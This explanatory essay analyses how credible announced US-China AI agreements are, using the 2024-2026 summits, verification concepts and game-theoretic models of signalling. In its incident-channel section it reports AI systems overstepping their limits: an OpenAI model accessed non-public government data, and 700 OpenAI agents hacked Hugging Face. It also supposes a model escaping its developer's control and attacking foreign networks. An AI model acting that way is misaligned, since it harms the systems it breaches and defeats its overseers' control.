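# Verifiable commitments and the credibility of announced progress in international AI agreements

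## What it takes for an announced AI agreement to be believed

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment by two or more governments about how they will build, trade or use the technology. It can cover weapons, the training of very capable models, the sale of chips or the sharing of safety tests. Such an agreement is credible when the parties and outsiders have good reason to expect each side to do what it announced. That expectation is hard to justify for AI because so much of the work happens inside private data centres and classified programmes. People who study the problem draw mainly on the history of arms control and on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

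A case from November 2026 shows the difficulty. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in any military decision that "SI" makes. (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) The Reuters report, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), rests on Bessent's word, and no published joint text sets out the understanding. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

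### Three questions

News reports of an announced AI agreement tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the two sides agreed on anything, whether each intends to keep the agreement, and whether anyone would notice if one of them broke it.

Observers can be certain of the answer to one of these questions and know nothing about another. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin jointly announced that they would stop aiming their strategic nuclear missiles at each other's countries. They had clearly agreed, and both may well have meant it. But neither government could inspect the other's missile computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

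Two governments sometimes also announce an agreement to do what each was going to do anyway. Both will then comply, but an observer will learn very little from this about how either would treat a promise that required it to give something up.

The three questions also call for different evidence. The text of an agreement and how it was drafted help show whether the agreement exists. A government's intentions have to be inferred from its interests, its past conduct and what it has been willing to give up. Whether a breach would be detected depends on which activities leave physical traces and who has access to those traces. A signing ceremony is good evidence that an agreement exists, but almost no evidence that the parties intend to comply or that a breach would be detected.

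### What each form of agreement binds

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires the parties to perform it in good faith. Signature alone usually obliges a state only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The full duties begin when the state ratifies. In the United States, ratifying a treaty in the constitutional sense requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

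Several forms of commitment are weaker than a treaty, and the AI diplomacy of 2026 includes examples of most of them. The treaty, declaration, joint statement and company examples in the table come from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

| Form | Whose words | What it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, including the founding agreement of an international body | One text, all parties | The states, in law, normally after ratification | Agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026 |
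| Political declaration or joint statement | One text, all parties | Nobody in law; every signatory politically, to the same wording | The Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains (2025); the AI Opportunity Partnership statement of the United States and 34 other nations (2026) |
| Separate readouts | Each government's own account of a meeting | Neither government to the other's version | Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting |
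| An official's remark | One official | At most the speaker's own government, and rarely in law | Bessent on CNBC |
| Company pledge | A firm, to a government or the public | The firm, as far as contract or consumer law reaches | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreeing in May 2026 to let a US government centre evaluate models before deployment |

The boundaries are less firm than a table makes them look. Courts go by what the parties meant to take on, whatever the document's title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to conclude one. Public statements can also be binding. In 1974 the same court held France to statements by its president and ministers that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific,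 because they had authority to commit France and the court found that they intended to. A treasury secretary's televised account of what two presidents said to each other is very different from such a statement, and could not commit China in any case.

Company pledges matter more in AI agreements than in older arms control because private firms do most of the work the agreements cover. A government that promises restraint in training AI models must also bind its companies, by statute, licence or contract. American policy in 2026 relies on the companies' consent. As Tanner and colleagues describe it, Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Under such a framework, a government can assure another state that it has asked its companies to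 comply, but it is harder to promise that they will.

### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Legal force settles what a state owes. It does not settle whether anyone will know if the state defaults, or what happens then.

Monitoring is the continuing collection of data, such as satellite images, electricity readings and shipping records. Verification means gathering and weighing evidence on whether a party is doing what it promised. It includes monitoring, occasional inspections and the final judgement on whether the party has complied. Enforcement is what the other parties do once they have found a breach.

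Suppose two states promise not to train any AI model with more than a certain amount of compute, the processing power used in training. Metering every large data centre would be monitoring. Verification would be determining whether three months of heavy load at one site came from a forbidden training run or from a company answering its customers' questions. If it was a training run, the other state might enforce the agreement by resuming its own training or cutting off chip exports.

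An agreement can fail at the last stage even when every earlier stage has worked. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, most of the world's states renounced war as an instrument of policy. Japan was a party to the pact, but it seized Manchuria in 1931 in full view. After a League of Nations commission investigated and reported, Japan left the League and kept the territory.

With AI the earlier stages are in doubt too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) places verification on a scale from easy cases, such as parents checking that a child has brushed its teeth, to hard ones, such as nuclear arms control, where the other side hides the facts. Harack puts AI towards the hard end because the activity is spread across chip factories, cloud providers, developers and users, most of which have reasons for secrecy. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and states fear that a rival will learn where they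 are vulnerable. Harack still considers verification possible, largely because newer computing methods let one party prove a fact about its data without handing the data over, but says a robust system would need some years of research, engineering and policymaking.

### Why a promise alone does not stop a race

The case for going to that trouble rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a simple model from game theory. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race, without first seeing the other's choice. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

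| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the gaps between them are chosen for convenience. Racing alone is best (5), followed by mutual restraint (3), a mutual race (1), and restraint while the other side races (0).

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing in either case. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

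Suppose both governments first publicly promise restraint. The promises don't change the payoffs, so the conclusion stays the same. Trust actually increases the advantage of racing. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B keeping its word. Restraining is then worth 3*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. The advantage of racing is therefore 1 + *q*, which rises from 1 when A is certain that B will cheat to 2 when A is certain that B will keep its word.

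Changing the payoffs can change the outcome. If a state faced a penalty greater than 2 for breaking its promise and racing, restraint would be its better choice whatever the other side did. The penalty might be sanctions or, if the two states expect to deal with each other again, the loss of future cooperation. But a breach has to be detected before anyone can penalize it, which is why verification matters.

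Some agreements need far less support. If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does better to restrain when B restrains (3 against 2) and to race when B races (1 against 0). This is a coordination game, in which each side wants to do what it said as long as it expects the other to do the same. Restraint is still worth 3*q* and racing is now worth 1 + *q*, so A should restrain whenever *q* is above one half. A promise can matter here, because anything that lifts A's confidence past that point changes what A does. But a promise is still not proof, because a state that secretly meant to race would also have a motive to sound cooperative, since it would get 2 instead of 1 if its rival held back.

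Which of the two games AI is depends largely on what leaders think racing alone would bring. Harack identifies two dangers that superintelligence might present, a permanent loss of human control and a decisive, permanent military advantage for the state that controls it, and regards the likelihood of both as unknown. A leader who focuses on the military advantage will value racing alone at 5 or higher, while one who mostly fears losing control may value it below 3 and so find restraint worthwhile if the other side can be persuaded to join.

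Two countries can also play both games at once. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said keeping a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that he said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. His first remark implies that human control is a coordination game. That is plausible for the decision to start a war, which few leaders would want to hand to a machine, but less so for air defence or cyber operations, where a side that waits for a human decision may lose to one that does not.

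### Hidden intentions and the commitment problem

An outsider usually cannot tell which set of payoffs a government has in mind, and even one who could might be unable to rely on its promise. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished these two obstacles in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an article on why states fight even though war is wasteful.

Fearon's starting point was that there is nearly always a deal that both sides should prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1 in total, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1. The first state can expect 0.5 from fighting (0.6 less 0.1) and the second 0.3 (0.4 less 0.1). Any division that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore leaves both better off than war. That range is as wide as the two costs combined, so such a deal exists whenever war is costly,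 and the question is why states sometimes fail to reach it.

One obstacle is that governments have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and each gains by exaggerating them, so a rival cannot learn them just by asking. In an AI agreement, governments are tempted to exaggerate their goodwill. A state that plans to race wants its rival to hold back, since that raises its own payoff from 1 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it will say the same things as a sincere state.

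Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot be believed when it promises something it will later have reason not to do. This problem can remain even when neither side is hiding anything. Fearon's leading example is a state whose power is growing. It may offer generous terms today and mean them, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand better ones. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while the odds are still good. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, but gave them less weight.

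AI could produce a severe version of the problem. If being first conferred a permanent military advantage, no one could punish a state that broke its promise and succeeded, so the promise would be least reliable when the stakes were highest. It would then be very important to detect a breach early, while the other side could still respond.

The two obstacles call for different remedies, and it is easy to apply the wrong one. More dialogue, or a gesture of good faith that involves real sacrifice, may persuade a rival that a government is sincere. Neither reduces a temptation to cheat that both governments can already see. That requires changing the incentives, or exposing cheating soon enough that it is no longer worthwhile. The opposite mistake is to insist on intrusive inspection for a promise that both sides had every reason to keep, and so lose an agreement that would have held without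 it.

### The order of the steps

Anyone judging an announcement should begin with the texts, because compliance can't be tested until the terms are clear. The next things to examine are each government's statements and acts, which are evidence of its intentions, and then market prices, which reflect how people with money at stake interpreted the news. After that, they should ask whether each side would still have reason to keep the promise once the other had begun to rely on it. They should consider what inspectors could check only after answering these questions. Chips, training runs and models leave far more physical and digital traces than a human's part in a military decision, so the two need separate treatment. How much inspection would be enough, and whether governments would accept it, depends on all of these earlier findings. The last step is to follow the promise over months and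 years, from the announcement to evidence that the parties have complied.

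## Establishing what the two sides have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI at half a dozen meetings since 2024. Each government has usually published its own readout afterwards, so an observer has to compare the two to find out what they agreed. News stories are a poor substitute because reporters often combine both readouts and officials' later remarks into one description of a deal.

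### How to compare two readouts

The first step is to collect each government's own text as first published, with its date and, if possible, in the original language. Interviews and news reports are kept separate. A news report that quotes an official text at length can substitute for it, but ten reports of the same briefing count as one source.

The next step is to compare the texts subject by subject, noting what matches, what differs and what appears in only one. Verbs need particular attention. A government that writes "the two sides agreed" is claiming a shared commitment. "The president called for" records a request, and "the leaders discussed" records only that the subject came up.

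For each promise, write down five things:

- whom it binds
- what they have to do, or stop doing
- the threshold at which the duty begins
- the date by which they have to act
- how anyone will check

An answer should stay blank if it appears in neither text, even if an official later explains the point, because the other government has not accepted that explanation.

Later statements and conduct go underneath, in date order. They can help an observer choose between two readings of an unclear phrase. Treaty lawyers use them this way under the Vienna Convention, which allows them to consider how the parties have applied a treaty if that practice shows that the parties agree on its meaning. But conduct can't add a promise that neither government wrote down.

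### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Researchers at Fudan University trace the official talks to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco to start a government dialogue on AI. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, and the two delegations published separate accounts. The Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither side announced a commitment or a date for a second round, so an observer can't fill in any of the five entries for Geneva, even though the meeting took place as promised.

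In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their readouts. The statement needs no threshold, since it covers every such decision, but it sets no date and includes no means of checking compliance. It also covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision.

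### Beijing, May 2026

After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, only China formally announced an agreement on AI. On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May lists an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At that point, Trump and Bessent had confirmed the dialogue only informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

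The presidents probably agreed on something about AI, since talks followed in September, but an observer with only the American fact sheet would have concluded that they had not. The omission of AI was weak evidence, because the White House had written the fact sheet to advertise gains for American workers, farmers and industry.

Bessent and Guo also described different things. A protocol would normally contain rules of conduct, whereas a dialogue, which is what materialised, only requires officials to meet. In June, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, opened with nearly the same words Guo had used. The repetition showed the official Chinese line but did not independently confirm what happened at the meeting.

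### New York and Washington, September 2026

The September talks were the first between the two governments on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent told journalists the dialogue now existed and the two sides might meet again in about two months. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work.

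On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the same talks as the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The article does not mention the proposed alert system. The talks were the first on AI under that mechanism, but the two governments had already met in Geneva. The mechanism matters more than whether the talks were the first, because it put them in the hands of trade and finance officials, who do not command either country's armed forces.

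Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its September *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the evening of 25 September, and the Chinese text followed the next day. The table gives the passages on AI, with the American wording taken from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

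| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
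| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

The sentences are so similar that officials almost certainly drafted them together, but they differ slightly on timing. A meeting in October would have satisfied the White House text but not the Chinese one. A late November meeting would satisfy the Chinese text, but it would be late under the American one if "by November" meant before the month began.

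The American text uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI", but the two terms are probably synonyms in American usage, because Trump has said that all US documents will use SI in place of AI. If "super intelligence" meant only systems that outperform people, the mismatch would be more serious, because the American text would cover far fewer incidents than the Chinese text.

The White House's claim that both leaders adopted the new term, SI, is unusually easy to test because anyone can see which word a government uses. Chinese officials kept saying AI, both in the list of outcomes on 26 September and at the foreign ministry on 28 September, so China's public language does not reflect the shared commitment that the White House reported. Xi may have accepted only that Americans would say SI.

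China's record also contains a one-sided claim. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes Xi as saying during the talks that the two sides could together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI. After the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two presidents had agreed to prevent misuse and abuse jointly, according to *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (Guangming Online, 2026). Wang's account turned a possibility Xi had raised into an agreement. Neither the AI item in China's own list of outcomes nor the matching American passage includes that agreement.

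Where the texts match, each government has publicly accepted the same undertaking and can quote the other's words back at it. This is useful because it establishes that an agreement exists, but it does not show that the two governments want the same thing from it. They agreed to hold the same meetings but disagreed about what the meetings should lead to. On 28 September, Guo called the dialogue an important pathway for "global AI for good and for all" and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

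### What the incident channel leaves open

The channel is the most concrete item in the September texts, but they leave most of its details unspecified and set no date for opening it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in the public materials on who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

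Two incidents from the summer show how much depends on the threshold. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In both cases an American company's systems acted without authorisation, and neither target was Chinese. The September texts do not settle whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about either incident.

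Bessent's own descriptions point to different answers. On 20 September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, which might include an attack by criminals using somebody else's model. In a speech in New York on 10 November he spoke of a serious incident involving a country's own SI models. The first description would cover the OpenAI cases only if they endangered one of the two countries, while the second would cover them if they counted as serious. China has not published either description.

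The channel also binds governments, although most incidents will begin inside companies. A government can only pass on what a company has told it, and Lim and Kok identified the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the proposal.

The most dangerous omission could be a duty to respond. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose an American model escapes its developer's control and begins probing Chinese networks, and Washington sends a warning. If Beijing has no agreed way to ask questions or request a shutdown, its officials must decide for themselves whether the warning is honest.

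News reports of the November speech also differed. The Straits Times, in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), wrote that the planned exchanges cover testing methods and a direct channel for alerts. ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026), in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, added that the plan involved no commitment to slow AI development. For Xinhua, Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, wrote "artificial intelligence" where Bessent had said "super intelligence", kept the passage on shared risks and misunderstandings, and left out the channel. China had already confirmed the channel in its own official text, which carries far more weight than a report on a gala dinner, so the omission gives little reason to think Beijing had lost interest.

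### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is harder to establish because the only detailed account comes from Bessent, who gave more than one version. In the CNBC interview, as AsiaOne quoted it, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Bessent later said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

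These are different promises. The first would apply when a drone's software picks a target. The last would apply only to the start of a large operation, and a military could satisfy it by having a general approve the plan and leaving everything afterwards to machines. "Involved" also requires little, since a person who watches a screen is arguably involved. The first task is to find out which version, if any, China accepted, and whether an inspector could tell the difference is a separate problem.

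The Chinese readout does not help Bessent's case. It does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua attributes the call for human control of AI to Xi alone. Elsewhere in the readout, the drafters wrote that "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for the wider relationship, but they did not use that phrase for AI.

This is not a denial. The White House had left AI out of its May fact sheet even though the two presidents had apparently agreed to a dialogue, and Beijing could have had its own reasons for leaving something out in November. Bessent's account is also plausible, since China had accepted in Lima a similar sentence about nuclear weapons. It is quite possible that Xi said something general about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent later described the exchange in military terms.

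A Chinese confirmation or denial would be stronger evidence than any further American account. In May, China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue in answer to a question at a daily briefing, four days after Trump's visit ended, so those briefings are the obvious place to look. A useful answer would have to address military use, because repeating that AI must stay under human control would only restate Xi's position.

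For the promises with the most content, the five entries now look like this:

| Promise | Binds | Action | Threshold | Date | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima: nuclear weapons | Both governments | Maintain human control over the decision to use them | Every use | None | None |
| Washington: dialogue | Both governments | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Not needed | November 2026 | See whether officials meet |
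| Washington: incident channel | Both governments | Set up a channel | None | None | None |
| Shenzhen: military operations | Both, but only in Bessent's account | Involve a human before launch | "Major", undefined | None | None |

The dialogue is the only one with a date, and it is unclear whether the governments kept to it. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that they had not announced a separate date for the dialogue. The Korea Times had taken the White House wording to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Neither the Chinese readout of that meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview records a session of the dialogue.

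A firm answer is harder because the texts promise an "exchange" without specifying who must attend. Both governments could count what Trump and Xi said to each other about AI on 19 November. Stronger evidence would be an announcement naming the officials who met and the date. Both governments spoke publicly about the September talks within days.

### What the two governments did around the summits

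A week after Xi left Washington, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, as Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

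None of this breaks the September agreement, under which the United States promised to exchange views and set up a channel. But soon afterwards the American president dismissed the idea of working together, which favours reading the "SI Dialogue" narrowly, as a channel for exchanging views rather than the start of joint safety rules.

The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported. The restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. The US had promised nothing about chips in the AI passages of the September texts, so these measures did not breach them either. They show that Washington did not regard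 talks on AI risk as a reason to ease the competition over hardware.

The new restrictions also fit a Chinese prediction. Before the midterm elections in early November, a commentator told Asia Times that the United States would not compromise on export controls, and that its policy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote. The restrictions came within two weeks of the vote. But the timing may have another explanation. The administration was also dealing with spying allegations that involved Nvidia's former chief executive, and officials had disagreed in public over chip controls as a result. Conduct like this helps rule out generous readings of a text, but it is a much less reliable guide to motive.

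### The case for vague wording

Rivals can leave blanks in an agreement in good faith, because they might never begin if they insisted on settling every definition first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built", and that later meetings could take up harder subjects such as the use of AI in weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, by contrast, told them that an alert system does not require strategic trust, because it rests on both countries being vulnerable. In Sun's view, officials could add contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures to help establish the facts early in a crisis.

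Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends even lower expectations. It argues for regular contact between technical experts in the main government agencies, without negotiating mutual concessions. By that standard, the dialogue's loose purpose is appropriate, and it would be unfair to criticize it for not setting limits, since nobody was trying to set them.

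Cold War history gives this defence some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 without defining the emergencies in which they would use it. They set a threshold only eight years later, in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war.

The AI channel compares less well with the same precedent on practical matters. The 1963 memorandum had an annex that specified the cable route, the teleprinters at each end and the arrangements for keeping them running. Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable, and their record with crisis lines is poor. Lim and Kok recalled that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Two governments can reasonably postpone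 defining "incident" while they learn what they need to tell each other, but they have less excuse for not saying who will answer, since without that the channel cannot work even in an emergency that both would recognise.

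## Judging what a statement or a costly act reveals

Once an observer knows what two governments announced, they can judge how much the announcement should change the probability that the agreement is real, meaning that both governments intend to keep it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, uses three numbers. The first is the prior, the probability the observer gave to a real agreement before the announcement. The other two are the probability that governments with a real agreement would announce it and the probability that governments with a hollow one would.

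Suppose the observer's prior is 30%, so that out of 100 similar meetings, 30 produce real agreements and 70 produce hollow ones. If governments announce 90% of the real agreements and 60% of the hollow ones, the observer will hear 27 announcements of real agreements and 42 of hollow ones. The chance that any one announced agreement is real is 27 out of 69, or 39%, so an announcement raises the observer's belief by only nine points. If governments announced just 10% of the hollow agreements, the observer would hear 27 announcements of real agreements and 7 of hollow ones, and an announcement would raise belief to 79%.

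Only the insincere governments' behaviour differs between the two cases. Sincere governments nearly always announce their agreements, so the useful estimate is how likely governments would have been to say the same words without meaning them. Nobody has reliable percentages for AI diplomacy, so an observer has to work from the governments' motives.

Silence can be more informative than an announcement. In the first case, governments fail to announce 3 real agreements and 28 hollow ones, so an observer who hears nothing should lower the probability that an agreement is real from 30% to about 10%. This inference holds only where a sincere government would be expected to speak, which is why Beijing's silence on military AI after Shenzhen is hard to interpret.

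### Cheap talk

Most summit announcements are cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and that the speaker loses nothing by making. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks job applicants how good they are and learns nothing, because all of them will say they are good. But two people whose interests coincide completely can just tell each other the truth.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between those extremes, and its model fits the planned US–China incident channel. Suppose again that an American AI model escapes and attacks Chinese networks. Only Washington knows the severity of the incident, *m*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Beijing chooses how much of its network to disconnect, *y*, and would like *y* to equal *m*. Washington doesn't suffer the disruption of disconnecting and would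 like a slightly stronger response, *m* + *b*, where the bias *b* measures how far the two governments' interests diverge. Each government wants *y* to be as close as possible to its own ideal.

Suppose *b* is 0.1. If Beijing took every report at face value, Washington would add 0.1 to each one. Beijing would expect this and subtract 0.1, Washington would then add more, and Beijing would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

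Washington can credibly send only two messages, "minor" for a severity below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above it. Beijing responds to each with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the severity is exactly 0.3, Washington would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the response to "minor" when the severity is below 0.3 and the response to "serious" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

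For any bias, the dividing line *x* has to satisfy

*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches zero and the "minor" category disappears. At that bias or above, Washington would send the same alarm whatever had happened, and Beijing would ignore it. Three distinct messages are possible only when the bias is below one twelfth. Sobel and Crawford proved that, in general, the informed side can do no better than report which interval the truth lies in. Officials designing an incident channel might therefore do better with two or three alert levels than with a detailed scale that encourages exaggeration.

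Promises about one's own future conduct need different tests, and *Cheap Talk* (Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, 1996) proposes two. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when the speaker intended to keep it.

Arrangements for using a channel pass both tests. Suppose Beijing says that a particular duty office will answer alerts. If Washington believes this and calls that office, Beijing will want someone there to pick up. If Beijing meant to staff a different office, it would gain nothing by sending Washington to the wrong one. Statements alone can settle these arrangements, but not whether a government will pick up the phone when the incident embarrasses it.

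In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. In the coordination game it is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a government that secretly planned to race would make the same promise. Farrell and Rabin took this weakness seriously, but suspected that talk would often help people coordinate in such a game anyway. That seems reasonable where both governments mainly fear losing control of AI.

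### When diplomats' words still inform

Governments put a great deal of effort into talking to each other, which suggests they learn something from it. Anne Sartori argues in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) that a state caught bluffing will find it harder to persuade others in the next dispute, so it has a reason to tell the truth when less is at stake. Sartori later used this argument to explain why Washington dismissed China's warnings before China entered the Korean War in 1950, partly because Beijing had recently failed to carry out threats to take Taiwan. The incentive to be honest depends on other states discovering the lie, and they might never discover a lie about a secret training run.

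In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Robert Trager pointed to a different risk, that the listener may believe the speaker and act on it. A state that hears a serious threat may arm itself, look for allies or break off cooperation. A government will accept that risk only over something it cares about, so even a private threat carries information. But this logic works much better for threats than for reassurance, because a rival that believes a promise of restraint relaxes, which a state planning to cheat would welcome.

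Private talks can also achieve things that leave no public trace. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) models a crisis in which both governments answer to people at home. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can be just as effective because the other government can give way without humiliation. Kurizaki's example is the dispute between the United States and Britain over the Alaskan boundary, settled in 1903. A thin public text is therefore weak evidence that two leaders achieved little in private. It is equally weak evidence that either made a particular concession, and an official who reports one from a closed meeting is asking listeners to rely on that official's reputation.

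### Why leaders announce early

Domestic politics gives leaders a motive to announce agreements that are not yet firm. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described a negotiator as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and one with the legislators, ministries, firms and voters whose support the deal will need. He called the set of deals a home audience would accept its win-set. An agreement can last only if it lies inside both countries' win-sets.

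Putnam's main case was the Bonn summit of 1978, at which West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its domestic oil price rise to the world level. In each country a faction already wanted the policy but could not get it through alone. The international bargain helped them because their opponents could now stop the policy only by breaking a promise to allies. A leader who announces a deal before settling it at home may be trying to overcome domestic opposition in the same way, or may simply want credit while the deal is getting publicity.

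Both motives make hollow announcements more common, so they raise the 60% in the opening example. They also show how a sincere leader can fail. Putnam separated voluntary defection, when a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, when it can't get the agreement through at home. An AI agreement may need the cooperation of armed forces and private developers as well as legislators. A defence ministry that repeats a promise about military AI in its own name therefore tells observers more than a finance official who reports it.

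### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that a sincere party would find worth the cost and an insincere one would not. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a sincere state and 6 to an insincere one, and that an act costs either state 7. The sincere state gains 3 by doing it, while the insincere state would lose 1 and so does not do it. Observers can therefore tell that a state that does it is sincere. If the act cost 5, both would do it and observers would learn nothing. If it cost 12, neither would do it. The act distinguishes sincere states from insincere ones only when its cost lies between 6 and 10.

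The size of a sacrifice is a poor guide to a state's sincerity on its own, because a rich state can afford a large gesture even if it is insincere, while a sincere state may be unable to afford one.

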